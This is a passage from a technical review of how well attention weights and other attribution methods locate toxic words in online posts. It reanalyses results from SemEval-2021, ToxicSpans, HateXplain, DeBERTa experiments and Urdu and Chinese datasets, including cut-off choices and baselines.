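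Pluciński and Klimczak tried two rules. The first marks words whose weight exceeds a single threshold used for all posts. The second, a cumulative rule, marks words from heaviest to lightest until they cover a set share of the total weight. It marks fewer words when the weight is concentrated, and only one if that word holds most of the weight. They tested a range of settings for each rule and got the best results with a threshold of 0.12 and a share of 0.48.

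The rules give different results on the two example posts. The table's results for the longer post are based on assumed weights of 0.06 for "knows" and at most 0.05 for each of the other new words.

| Rule | Marked in the short post | F1 | Marked in the long post | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight above 0.15 | idiot, liar | 1.00 | idiot | 0.71 |
| Weight above 0.12 | idiot, liar | 1.00 | idiot, liar | 1.00 |
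| Top 2 words | idiot, liar | 1.00 | idiot, liar | 1.00 |
| Top 25% of words | idiot, liar | 1.00 | idiot, liar, complete, knows | 0.58 |
| Above the post's average | idiot, liar | 1.00 | idiot, liar, complete | 0.69 |
| Until 48% of the weight is covered | idiot | 0.71 | idiot, liar | 1.00 |

This invented pair of posts shows how the rules can go wrong, but one pair can't show which rule is best. The average rule overcorrects for length here. When the post doubled in length, the cut-off halved but the old weights fell by only 30%, so "complete" ended up above the cut-off. The cumulative rule does better on the long post than on the short one because "idiot" alone covers 48% of the weight in the short post, and the rule stops before it reaches "liar".

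Similarly, in 25 of the 100 real posts that Rusert examined, a stronger toxic word overshadowed the one that the system missed. One post calls its target "stupid", "a total poser" and "a fool", and the system marked "stupid" and "fool" but not "poser". Pluciński and Klimczak also found that attention left many toxic words unmarked. They suggest that a single very toxic word may be enough for the classifier to recognise the post as toxic, so the other toxic words get little weight. If that is right, lowering the cut-off will recover some of the missed words but also mark harmless ones with similar weights.

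### Tuning on marked posts

Most teams choose the cut-off by grid search. They run the classifier over a set of posts that people have marked, store the weights, calculate the average F1 for each candidate cut-off, and choose the one with the highest. The search is quick because the classifier runs only once. If the short example were the only tuning post and the candidates were 0.08, 0.15 and 0.30, the search would pick 0.15. Schouten and colleagues searched 23 values, from −0.05 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025. The range starts below zero because some attribution methods, unlike attention, give negative scores.

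The search for a cut-off uses posts in which people have marked the offensive words, so attention-based rationale extraction still needs some span annotation. Pavlopoulos and colleagues learned the weights in their 2022 version from post labels alone, which is all they say the method needs, but they tuned the cut-off on development data in each of their five random splits. A tenth of the dataset is about 1,100 posts with human marks. This is still far less annotation than sequence labelling needs, because the marks are used only to set one number. A few hundred marked posts might be enough, though these papers did not test how few would do.

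It isn't clear that tuning the cut-off gains much over Rusert's average rule. In the competition, Rusert's attention system reached an F1 of 0.501 without tuning, while Pluciński and Klimczak's reached 0.497 with it. The systems used different recurrent networks and training data, so the comparison is rough. Pluciński and Klimczak thought that tuning had pushed their system to mark a certain number of words, which may have added false alarms. Nearly every post in the competition's training set has a toxic span, so tuning on these posts will favour cut-offs that mark at least one word.

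A tuned cut-off also depends on how much text people marked in the tuning posts. It will be lower if they highlighted whole phrases than if they highlighted single words. The amount marked can vary even within one dataset. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that toxic spans in the competition averaged 13.11 characters in the training set and 7.89 in the test set, so a cut-off fitted to the training posts may have been too low for the test posts.

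Scores can also fall sharply when a system moves from one dataset to another. Schouten and colleagues trained a classifier and tuned its cut-off on one dataset, then applied both to the other. They didn't include attention, but integrated gradients was their best attribution method on familiar data:

| Tested on | Trained and tuned on | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Competition | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.770 |
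| Competition | HateXplain | 0.350 | 0.331 | 0.611 |
| HateXplain | HateXplain | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.571 |
| HateXplain | Competition | 0.342 | 0.440 | 0.376 |

The most likely cause of this loss is that the classifier gave high scores to the wrong words, since it had learnt from a different kind of post. The amount of text that people marked probably explains little of the loss, because Schouten and colleagues found similar average shares in the two datasets, 13.2% of a post in the competition and 15.7% in HateXplain. A badly placed cut-off doesn't fit the results well either. A cut-off that is too low adds marks and mainly hurts precision, while one that is too high removes marks and mainly hurts recall. Precision and recall both fell on both datasets, by 27 and 16 points on the competition's posts and by 26 and 20 on HateXplain. The experiment changed the classifier and the cut-off together,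 so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from each. Tuning a new cut-off on a few marked posts from the new source would be an easy way to find out.

### The UTNLP system

Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021) at the University of Tehran report the fullest published search for a cut-off on attention weights in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*. They started from the idea that a classifier with an attention layer would learn to put weight on the hateful words.

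They took the attention weights from a separate layer on top of BERT, not from BERT itself. BERT turned each token into a vector, the attention layer weighted those vectors, and two further layers classified the whole post. This gave one weight per token, as in the BiLSTM, so they didn't have to choose between layers or heads. They trained the system on 289,298 Civil Comments posts, half of them toxic, and it classified 85% of posts correctly.

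During this training they froze BERT and adjusted only the layers on top. When they trained BERT as well, the system did worse at finding toxic spans. They don't explain why. One possibility is that training BERT spreads the evidence of toxicity over many tokens, so the attention layer can detect toxicity without singling out the insult itself.

The system marked no words in posts that the classifier judged non-toxic. For other posts, Salemi and colleagues averaged the weights of each word's pieces, then searched for the best combination of two settings, the percentage of top-scoring words to consider and the minimum weight a word must have. The best combination was the top 75% of words with a minimum weight of 0.0001. They then removed stop-words, which are common words like "the" and "of". This rule reached an F1 of 0.601 in development and 0.609 in the competition, so the two settings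 don't seem to have been overfitted to the development posts.

These settings look very loose. The average post has 35 words, so the top 75% is about 26 words, while toxic spans average 2.29 words. Most of the filtering must have come from the minimum weight and the stop-word list, which is possible only if most words had almost no weight. Salemi and colleagues did observe that the attention layer gave one word a large weight and the others very little.

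The same rule would do badly on more evenly spread weights. In the short example post it would mark "complete" along with the two insults, and in the longer one it would mark every word that isn't a stop-word. Pluciński and Klimczak's best cut-off, 0.12, was more than a thousand times higher, although both teams were looking for toxic spans in the same competition. The right cut-off evidently depends on the network as much as on the dataset, so copying one from another paper is risky.

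Salemi and colleagues tried several ways to improve on the rule:

| Selection method | F1 in development |
|---|---|
| Top 75%, minimum weight 0.0001, no stop-words | 0.601 |
| The same, also removing words with positive sentiment | 0.601 |
| The same again, plus every word from a list of hate words | 0.496 |
| Decision tree | 0.360 |
| Neural network | 0.354 |

The list of 1,616 hate words lowered the score by ten points because the system marked those words wherever they appeared, even if they had almost no attention weight. At least in this experiment, attention weights provided information that the word list lacked.

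The results for the decision tree and the neural network are harder to explain. Both received each word's attention weight, part of speech and sentiment, and whether the word was on the list, so they should have been able to learn something close to the simple rule. Yet they did slightly worse than marking every word with negative sentiment (0.378). Perhaps they learnt to mark too few words. Only a small share of words are toxic, so a model trained to classify as many words correctly as possible can do well by marking almost none, but its F1 will then be poor. The grid search avoids this problem because it picks the settings with the best F1 directly.

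The system found 78% of single-word spans but only 16% of multi-word spans in full. Salemi and colleagues attribute this to the focus on one word. Their stop-word filter must have made it worse, since a system that never marks "of" can't mark all of "piece of crap". The overall score fell less than one might expect because only about a tenth of the test posts have more than one toxic word.

### What the score of 0.808 means

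Salemi and colleagues also ran the system with what they call the true sentence-level labels instead of the classifier's predictions, and F1 rose to 0.808. They concluded that a better post-level classifier would lead to better spans. The score is ten points above that of the competition's winner, but it depends on what the true labels were, and the paper doesn't define them or say which posts the experiment used.

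The scores make it hard to believe that they were toxicity labels, although that is the natural reading. The competition contained only posts that earlier raters had found toxic, so every label would have been "toxic" and the system would have looked for words to mark in every post. On the test set, a system that marks something in every post can score at most 0.803, even if its marks are perfect wherever there is a span to find. On the development posts, 6.1% of which have no span, it would have needed an average F1 of 0.86 on the others. That isn't believable either, because the team's own sequence labellers, which were trained on marked spans, scored at most 0.652 in cross-validation.

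The number makes more sense if "non-toxic" meant that the annotators had no agreed span in the post. The system would then have marked nothing in exactly the posts where that was correct. This gives it a perfect score on 19.7% of test posts, so it needs to average only 0.76 on the rest to reach that number. This fits the other results fairly well. About 70% of test posts have a single toxic word, and finding 78% of those words without marking anything else would add 0.55 to the 0.197, for a total of 0.75. The posts with several toxic words could supply the remaining 0.06 if they averaged about 0.6, and finding one of two equally long toxic words already scores 0.67.

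If this reading is right, the 0.808 came partly from the human marks that the system was supposed to predict, and it is little evidence of the value of a better toxicity classifier. A perfect toxicity classifier would call every post in the competition toxic. UTNLP might still have gained something from one, because its own classifier must have rejected some posts that contained insults. Schouten and colleagues found no such gain with a different classifier. In their tests on the competition's posts, integrated gradients scored 0.576 when every post was treated as toxic and 0.579 when a BERT classifier decided which posts were toxic.

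### A separate threshold for each comment

Satława, Zamłyńska and colleagues (2021), in *SRPOL DIALOGUE SYSTEMS at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found a more principled way to choose a threshold, but for a sequence labeller. They trained BERT on marked spans to estimate the probability that each token is toxic, and gave each character the probability of its token. For each comment, they then chose the number of characters to mark that gave the highest expected F1, rather than marking everything above the usual 0.5.

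To do this they sort the $n$ characters of a comment from most to least probable and consider marking the first $k$. Let $k_1$ be the number of marked characters that people marked too, and $k_2$ the number of characters that people marked and the system left out. F1 is then $2k_1/(k+k_1+k_2)$. Nobody knows $k_1$ and $k_2$ for a new comment, but the model's probabilities say how likely each combination is, so the expected F1 is

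$$f(k)=\sum_{k_1=0}^{k}\sum_{k_2=0}^{n-k} P(S_{1:k}=k_1)\,P(S_{k+1:n}=k_2)\,\frac{2k_1}{k+k_1+k_2}$$

Here $S_{1:k}$ is the number of characters that people marked among the first $k$, and $S_{k+1:n}$ is the number they marked among the rest. Satława and colleagues pick the $k$ with the highest $f(k)$, using an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the comment's length.

The best threshold differs between comments. Suppose a comment has two suspicious words of equal length, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and no other word is in question. Marking only the first gives an expected F1 of 0.78 and marking both gives 0.75, so it is better to leave the second word out. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, marking only the first gives 0.52 and marking both gives 0.59. The second word's probability is the same as before, but it should now be marked because the system is less sure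 of the first.

The calculation assumes that each character is toxic or harmless independently of the others. This is false, because annotators nearly always mark whole words, and Satława and colleagues call it a crude approximation. They compared the method with a fixed threshold of 0.5 on four versions of the training data. Two versions had added "resampled" posts, in which a language model replaced some harmless words in existing posts, and two had added posts from a language model that writes new comments and marks their toxic spans.

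| Training data | F1 with a fixed 0.5 | F1 with a threshold per comment |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts only | 0.6688 | 0.6664 |
| Original and generated posts | 0.6666 | 0.6643 |
| Original and resampled posts | 0.6644 | 0.6670 |
| Original, resampled and generated posts | 0.6643 | 0.6700 |

The method helped a little with resampled data and hurt a little without resampling. Satława and colleagues conclude that it is useful when the training data is noisy. But the largest difference was 0.006, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the method may have had no real effect.

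Applying this method to attention would take an extra step, because attention weights aren't probabilities. A weight of 0.55 on "idiot" doesn't mean there is a 55% chance that people would mark it. If a post contains two insults that everyone would mark, both should have a probability near 1, but their weights can't add up to more than 1. Someone would first have to estimate from marked posts how often people mark a word with a given weight in a post of a given length. That would probably take more span annotation than choosing a single cut-off, and the main reason for using attention was to avoid span annotation.

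## How well attention finds toxic spans in benchmark tests

The idea of using attention weights to find offensive words came out of work on comment moderation. In 2017 Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained recurrent classifiers on 1.6 million comments from a news portal and 115,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. A companion paper, *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, 2017), names the portal as Gazzetta, a Greek sports site whose moderators had accepted or rejected each comment. The recurrent classifier outperformed the previous best system, DETOX, which uses short sequences of words or characters. The recurrent classifier did better both when moderating alone and when sharing the work with people, and adding attention improved it further.

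According to *Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings* (2017), by the same team, attention could highlight possibly abusive words for moderators reviewing "difficult" comments.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the highlights, because a better classifier doesn't necessarily highlight the right words. In 2022 Pavlopoulos and colleagues said the earlier highlighting had worked reasonably well. The Gazzetta labels are also a limitation because they record moderators' decisions. The weights should therefore be high on words associated with rejection, which may differ from the words that readers would call toxic. Benchmarks in which people have marked the toxic words test the highlights more directly.

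### The 2021 competition

The SemEval competition in 2021 was the first large test. Pavlopoulos and colleagues scored valid entries from 91 teams, and most of the 36 teams that described their systems used sequence labelling. The winning team reached a character F1 of 70.83 out of 100, and the median was 67.58. The winning system took a majority vote among three BERT models for each character (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*). Each model scored between 69.3 and 69.5 alone.

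A few teams instead trained a toxicity classifier on post labels, then extracted the toxic words. Their results are in the table alongside the others. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Method | Trained on marked spans? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning system | Yes | 70.83 |
| Median team | Mostly | 67.58 |
| List of 119 words from the training spans | Yes | 64.98 |
| Attention layer on BERT (UTNLP) | No | 60.9 |
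| SHAP on BERT | No | 59.87 |
| LIME on a support vector machine | No | 59.21 |
| LIME on logistic regression | No | 58.88 |
| Ready-made list of 2,989 abusive words | No | 50.98 |
| Attention in an LSTM (Rusert) | No | 50.07 |
| Attention in an LSTM (Pluciński and Klimczak) | No | 49.70 |
| Input erasure on an LSTM (Rusert) | No | 38.29 |
| Random characters | No | 12.22 |

Pavlopoulos and colleagues left UTNLP's attention result out of their table of such methods, probably because the team's official entry used another method and scored 68.44. The omission matters because UTNLP's attention result is slightly above SHAP and LIME, while the attention results in the table are about ten points below them.

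They concluded that methods that work with any classifier (input erasure, LIME and SHAP) did better than attention. Their own numbers don't quite support this, since input erasure came last. The teams also didn't all use the same classifier. SHAP was applied to BERT, LIME to two simple linear classifiers, and attention weights came from LSTMs, so SHAP's lead over attention could be partly due to BERT's advantage over an LSTM. Rusert comes closest to a fair comparison, using an LSTM for both attention and input erasure, and found that attention did better by almost 12 points.

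Pluciński and Klimczak also tried to reduce the mixing of information between words, a known weakness of recurrent attention. They used a training technique that pushes the network's states apart, so that each state should carry more information about its own word. They still scored no better than Rusert, who did not use it. The two systems differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence against the technique.

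### How far a word list gets

The 119-word list did surprisingly well for such a simple method. Zhu and colleagues gave every word $w$ in the training posts a score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ inside toxic spans}}{\text{all occurrences of } w}$$

They kept the words that scored above 0.5 and marked them wherever they appeared in the test posts. The list's F1 was within six points of the winning system's, and its average precision was slightly higher, at 76.7 against 75.0. Adding synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, nearly doubled the list but lowered F1 to 64.09, because many synonyms were harmless.

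A good part of the competition therefore tested vocabulary. A method can score in the sixties without using context, as long as it draws on data about which words people mark. LSTM attention did not use such data, and it scored about 15 points lower than the word list.

It is fairer to compare attention with word lists made without the competition's spans. The best list built only from outside resources had 2,989 words and scored 50.98, about the same as the two LSTM systems. Rusert also built a list from post labels alone, by comparing how often words occur in toxic and non-toxic posts, and it scored 41.55. Rusert's attention system beat that list by more than eight points, and UTNLP's beat the 2,989-word list by ten. Attention can evidently do better than a list that needs as little annotation, but two of the three attention systems only matched the downloadable 2,989-word list.

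### The ToxicSpans experiments of 2022

Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in their 2022 paper. They split the 11,000 ToxicSpans posts at random five times, each time using 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. The sequence labellers trained on the marked spans, while the toxicity classifiers trained on the same posts without the spans, plus an equal number of non-toxic posts. The scores below are averages over the five splits, with standard errors under one point.

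BiLSTM attention reached an F1 of 57.7. A BiLSTM trained on marked spans scored only 1.2 points higher, at 58.9. The best system, at 63.0, was a sequence labeller built on SpanBERT, a version of BERT whose pretraining involves predicting whole missing phrases.

Attention from BERT scored only 49.1, lower than attention from the BiLSTM, although BERT was the better classifier. On a balanced test of 3,000 posts, BERT's AUC for separating toxic from non-toxic posts was 96.1, compared with 90.9 for the BiLSTM.

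Pavlopoulos and colleagues estimate that marking spans costs about three times as much as labelling whole posts, so they also tested whether more post labels would help. They added 80,000 posts to the BiLSTM classifier's training data, making the dataset more than five times larger. The classifier's AUC rose from 90.9 to 94.2, and the F1 of its attention rose from 57.7 to 58.8, almost the same as that of the BiLSTM trained on spans. The F1 gain is small for so many extra posts and not much larger than the standard error. Still, both scores rose for the BiLSTM, so better classification does not by itself make attention worse at finding toxic spans.

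The simplest baseline, which flagged every word that people had marked in the training posts, scored 41.0. Pavlopoulos and colleagues took the gap between it and the other systems as a sign that whether a word is toxic depends on context. However, this was a weak baseline. A similar lookup in the 2021 competition scored 41.61, while a list that kept only words with a score above 0.5 reached 64.98. The filter removes words like "of" and "the", which get into the list through phrases such as "piece of crap". A filtered list would probably have done much better on ToxicSpans too.

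### Compared with marking nothing

A system that never marks anything gets a score equal to the percentage of posts with no agreed span. In the 2022 data that is 48.7%, so the system would score about 48.7, almost the same as BERT attention. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not run this baseline, but its score follows from their scoring rule and the published percentage.

The published share was in some doubt, but their random baseline suggests it is right. If the baseline marks each word with a probability of one half, it should find about half the toxic characters in posts that have a span and score zero on nearly all the others. Its average recall was 25.4%, which implies that about 50.8% of the posts have a span and 49.2% have none.

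| System on ToxicSpans | F1 | Difference from marking nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT sequence labeller | 63.0 | +14.3 |
| BERT sequence labeller | 59.7 | +11.0 |
| BiLSTM sequence labeller | 58.9 | +10.2 |
| BiLSTM attention, 80,000 more posts | 58.8 | +10.1 |
| BiLSTM attention | 57.7 | +9.0 |
| BERT attention | 49.1 | +0.4 |
| Marking nothing | 48.7 | 0 |
| Lookup of words from training spans | 41.0 | −7.7 |

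BiLSTM attention keeps most of its advantage in this comparison. BERT attention has almost none, and the lookup does worse than an empty output.

The cut-off may explain why BERT attention scored 49.1, close to the 48.7 or so that an empty output gets. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tuned the cut-off on development posts, about half of which presumably had no toxic span. If the weights were useless for finding toxic words, the best cut-off would be so high that hardly any word passed it, and the method would still score about 48.7. Weights with no useful information could therefore have produced the 49.1, although the score doesn't prove that BERT's weights had none.

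Scores for only the posts that have a span would settle the matter, but Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not publish any. The overall F1 combines two abilities:

$$F = e\,a + (1-e)\,s$$

Here $e$ is the share of posts with no agreed span, $a$ is the share of those posts that the system leaves unmarked, and $s$ is its average F1 on the posts with a span. Many pairs of $a$ and $s$ give the same $F$. BERT attention would score 49.1 if it left every post without a span unmarked and had an average F1 of 0.8 on posts with a span, or if it left 64% of the posts without a span unmarked and had an average F1 of about 35 on posts with one.

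The SpanBERT labeller's published error counts, which cover 1,001 test posts from one of the splits, allow a rough estimate of $s$. Based on the published share of posts with no agreed span, about 487 of these posts had none and 514 had one. Of the posts with a span, the labeller marked nothing in 217, found only some of the spans in 18, marked too much in 10 and got about 269 exactly right. With partial credit for the 28 posts it got partly right, its F1 on posts with a span is about 56. Of the 487 posts without a span, it left 314 (64%) unmarked.

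Even the best system in the experiment therefore completely missed the toxic spans in about two in five of the posts that had any. If BiLSTM attention left the same share of posts without a span unmarked, its F1 on posts with spans would be about 51, not far behind the labeller's. The published results don't show whether it did.

The scoring rule may also have favored the BiLSTM over BERT. Both systems mark nothing when the classifier judges a post non-toxic. The BiLSTM is the weaker classifier, so it probably misclassifies more toxic posts as non-toxic. It gets a full score on any of these posts where the annotators agreed on no span.

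In the 2021 competition the same baseline was much weaker, because only 19.7% of the test posts had no span. Every attention system beat it by at least 30 points. The competition is therefore better evidence that attention can find toxic words, even though its attention scores were mostly lower than in 2022. The larger number of posts without a span also narrowed the differences between systems in 2022, since a system could earn points on nearly half the posts without finding any words. LSTM attention was about 21 points behind the winner of the competition, while BiLSTM attention was only 5 points behind the best labeller in 2022, but most of that apparent improvement may come from the data.

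Posts without a span also distort comparisons within the competition. Zhu and colleagues found that one type of labeller scored 77.1 on posts with several spans and 68.5 on posts with at most one. This gap is not good evidence that several insults are easier to find than one, because the second group includes all the posts with no span. Those make up roughly a fifth of the group, and the organisers note that systems did extremely poorly on them. If the labeller scored zero on all of them, it would have averaged about 88 on posts with exactly one span.

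### Posts from a new source

A platform that adopts one of these systems will usually have posts unlike the ones the system was trained on. Schouten and colleagues tested this most directly, by training on one dataset and testing on the other. They left out attention, so their results are only indirect evidence about it, but the attribution methods they tested, like attention, need only a classifier trained on post labels. The table shows F1 on toxic posts. Of the methods shown, saliency, a simple gradient method, is closest to attention in the amount of computation it needs.

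| Method | Competition posts, familiar | Competition posts, new | HateXplain posts, familiar | HateXplain posts, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT sequence labeller | 64.4 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 42.7 |
| Word list from training spans | 59.8 | 13.6 | 64.7 | 24.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 57.6 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 34.2 |
| Saliency | 53.6 | 33.2 | 44.1 | 39.0 |
| Larger ready-made word list | 46.1 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

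"New" means that the system had trained on the other dataset. On new data, sequence labelling lost about half its F1 on average, word lists from marked spans lost about two thirds, and attribution methods lost 38%. On new competition posts, both gradient methods beat the sequence labeller, and the word list from HateXplain's spans scored below the 19.7 that a system gets for marking nothing. People marked different kinds of words in the two datasets, and a system that learned directly from one dataset's marks probably learned what was particular to that dataset.

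Attention may hold up on new posts about as well as the gradient methods, since it also relies on post labels, but this has not been tested. If it does, it would suit a platform with no marked posts of its own better than the competition results suggest. The ready-made list would still be hard to beat, because it has no training data for new posts to differ from and it outperformed every trained system on new posts from both sources.

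Schouten and colleagues also examined samples of the errors on new posts. On both datasets, more than a third of the attribution errors involved missing an explicitly toxic word, compared with only 1.7% of the ready-made list's errors on competition posts. The list made other mistakes, such as marking "lame" inside "blame", which matching whole words would prevent. Schouten and colleagues doubted the human marks in 23.5% of the sampled errors on competition posts and 40.9% of those on HateXplain, so some predictions counted as errors may be correct.

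### A result from Urdu

In *MUTEX*, Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) collected 14,342 Urdu texts from social media, newspapers and YouTube and had annotators tag every toxic word. Their best sequence labeller reached a token F1 of 60.0. A method they call "ARE" reached 53.8 without training on the tags.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues use the same abbreviation for attention-based rationale extraction, but the Urdu method works differently. One network, the generator, selects some of the words, and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. The two train together on the loss

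$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,|R|$$

where $|R|$ is the number of selected words and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. The generator therefore learns to select as few words as it can without spoiling the classification. This involves no cut-off on attention weights, so the 53.8 is not a result for the method that Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested.

Another row in the same table, "Attention Analysis", is closer to it, with an F1 of 52.7. Elsewhere in the paper, Arshad and colleagues describe averaging the attention each token receives in the last layer and selecting tokens above 0.3. At most three tokens in a text can pass that cut-off, because the averages add up to 1. The row probably refers to this procedure, but it's unclear which model supplied the weights, because the table lists the method as needing only whole-text labels, while the paper describes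 the procedure for the sequence labeller, which was trained on tagged words.

Some of the dataset's statistics also conflict. Arshad and colleagues give the average text length as 7 to 9 tokens in one place and 102 in another. They report an average toxic span of 7.5 tokens, but the tag shares they report imply fewer than two. They also don't explain how they scored the 46% of texts that are non-toxic. If leaving a non-toxic text unmarked earned a perfect score, a model that marked nothing in any text would score at least 46 out of 100. The result fits the pattern of attention performing somewhat worse than sequence labelling, but it is only weak evidence for that pattern.

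### Chinese posts and language models

The least favourable result for attention comes from Chinese posts. In *ToxiTrace*, Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of finding toxic spans in 2,533 posts. Every post has annotated spans, so marking nothing would score zero, and the scores measure only how well each method finds the words. For the attribution methods, they trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on labels for whole posts.

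| Method | Precision | Recall | Character F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47.7 | 25.4 | 33.2 | 42 seconds |
| Gradient saliency, top 15% | 50.2 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 2 minutes |
| LIME | 33.9 | 81.6 | 47.9 | 27 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 76.5 | 37.0 | 49.9 | about 1.2 hours |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 15 minutes |
| ToxiTrace | 70.1 | 83.5 | 77.6 | 2 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 86.0 | 79.7 | about 1.5 hours |

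Attention came last, but not all of these comparisons are equally fair. Dividing each method's recall by its precision shows that attention marked about half as much text as the annotators did, and LIME marked 2.4 times as much as they did. LIME's marks were less precise than attention's, so its higher F1 comes from marking more text.

Integrated gradients is a better comparison because it marked about as much text as attention. Three quarters of what it marked was correct, compared with less than half for attention. If attention marked the top 15% of characters, which seems to have been the general rule, the annotators must have marked about 28% of the text. Marking text at random would then have a precision of about 28%, which is lower than attention's.

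Part of the problem may be that, as Li and colleagues point out, Chinese models usually treat each character as a token, while a toxic expression tends to run over several characters. High scores can then fall on scattered characters within an insult, and a top-15% rule marks only those. Their procedure instead starts a span where the scores rise steeply above the post's average and ends it where they drop again. With the same classifier and gradient scores, this raised F1 from 43.0 to 55.2. They don't report results for attention with this procedure, so attention might also have gained from a better rule.

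ToxiTrace changes the classifier itself. It takes rough spans from the gradients of a partly trained classifier and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct them. Further training then raises the gradients on the corrected spans and lowers them elsewhere. The resulting model is about as fast as the original classifier and more than twice as good as attention at finding spans. Training relies on a language model rather than people to mark the spans.

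Li and colleagues also had language models mark the toxic spans directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored highest, and more recent models may well do better. Larger models did better, but even Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, reached 68.2, about twice the score of attention. The published prompt states that every text contains a toxic fragment, which was true of these posts. In ordinary use, a model with that prompt would probably mark words in harmless posts too, so a classifier would have to filter those posts out first.

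Qwen3-8B would be a poor choice for that screening. On COLD, a Chinese dataset of offensive language, it classified 74.0% of texts correctly without training on the task, compared with 82.7% for the trained RoBERTa classifier. A platform could therefore use a small classifier to flag posts and have a language model mark the toxic words only in those, which would spare the slower model from processing most posts. This would probably work better than attention for a moderator who wants to find the insult quickly. But the marks would show which words the language model labels toxic, so a moderator couldn't use them to see why the classifier had flagged a harmless post.

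## Attention compared with other explanations on hate speech data

A moderator who wants to know why a classifier flagged a post needs an explanation that comes from the classifier itself. The 2021 competition didn't provide a fair comparison between attention and other explanation methods because the teams used different classifiers. Some hate speech studies apply several methods to the same classifier, compare the words each method highlights with those people marked, and check whether the highlighted words affect the classifier's output.

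### HateXplain classifiers trained only on labels

Mathew and colleagues trained four classifiers on HateXplain's three labels without using the human marks. Two of them, BERT and a recurrent network with pooling attention (BiRNN-Attn), have attention weights. The other two, a plain recurrent network (BiRNN) and one with convolutional layers in front (CNN-GRU), have none, so only LIME could explain them.

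| Classifier | Accuracy | Method | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.690 | Attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | 0.690 | LIME | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BiRNN-Attn | 0.621 | Attention | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN-Attn | 0.621 | LIME | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
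| CNN-GRU | 0.627 | LIME | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.648 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| BiRNN | 0.595 | LIME | 0.162 | 0.361 | 0.605 | 0.421 | −0.051 |

Attention and LIME matched the human rationales about equally well. Attention was slightly ahead on BERT, and LIME was slightly ahead on BiRNN-Attn except in IoU F1. The test set has only about 1,140 hateful or offensive posts, and Mathew and colleagues give no error margins, so a gap of one or two hundredths could easily be due to chance.

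BERT's attention did fairly well on HateXplain in absolute terms. People marked an average of about 5.5 of 23.4 tokens per post, so five tokens picked at random would get a token F1 of about 0.22. BERT's attention got 0.497, close to 0.52, the lower estimate of what one annotator would score against another. On ToxicSpans, it barely beat an empty output. HateXplain is easier in one respect, because people marked something in nearly every hateful or offensive post, so a method loses little by always picking five tokens.

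BERT has the best token F1 in the table and the worst IoU F1. The two scores can differ this much because IoU F1 gives credit only for whole spans. Suppose people marked a six-word phrase, and the five words selected by attention weight were three separate words inside it and two outside. Token F1 would be 0.55, but IoU F1 would be zero because each of the three correct words covers only a sixth of the phrase. BERT also splits unusual words into pieces, so a single slur may take up several of the five selections.

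Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME is more faithful than attention. Sufficiency supports this on both classifiers, but comprehensiveness supports it only on BiRNN-Attn. On BERT, removing the words with the highest attention weights lowered the prediction slightly more than removing the words LIME ranked highest. These tests also favor LIME because it chooses words by deleting parts of the post and measuring how the output changes, which is almost exactly what the two measures do.

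### A weaker result from DeBERTa

Herrewijnen and colleagues got much lower agreement from DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. They took its attention from the CLS row of the last layer, averaged over the heads, and calculated SHAP scores for 100 random test posts. Both are compared with the human marks by AUC, where 0.50 is chance. None of the classifiers in this table learned from the marks:

| Training posts | Classification F1 | Attention AUC | SHAP AUC |
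|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 14,102 (all) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 14,102, with attention spread out | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

With all the training posts, ordinary DeBERTa's attention reached an AUC of only 0.58. SHAP was no better, at 0.57.

The first row makes the SHAP figure look even weaker. The classifier trained on 100 posts had learned almost nothing about hate speech, yet its SHAP scores matched the human marks just as well. Perhaps SHAP gives low scores to punctuation and other tokens that people rarely mark, whatever the classifier has learned. Attention's agreement with the human marks did improve with training, from 0.51 to 0.58.

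The AUC of 0.58 is hard to reconcile with the AUPRC of 0.778 for BERT's attention on the same dataset. A ranking with that AUC would normally have an AUPRC only slightly above the share of tokens that people marked, which is about 0.4 in this version of the data. The gap may come partly from the more inclusive rule that Herrewijnen and colleagues used to merge the marks, and partly from the difference between DeBERTa and BERT. They also tested BERT, but their published BERT table for HateXplain repeats the figures for SST, a set of film reviews, so it can't help explain the gap.

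### Whether better classifiers give better explanations

The last row of the DeBERTa table shows most clearly that a more accurate classifier need not have more plausible attention. For that version, Herrewijnen and colleagues added a training loss that pushes the model to spread its attention over all the tokens. It classified better, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.68, but its attention ranked words no better than chance, as one would expect from nearly even weights. The classifier evidently didn't need uneven attention weights in its last layer to recognise hate speech.

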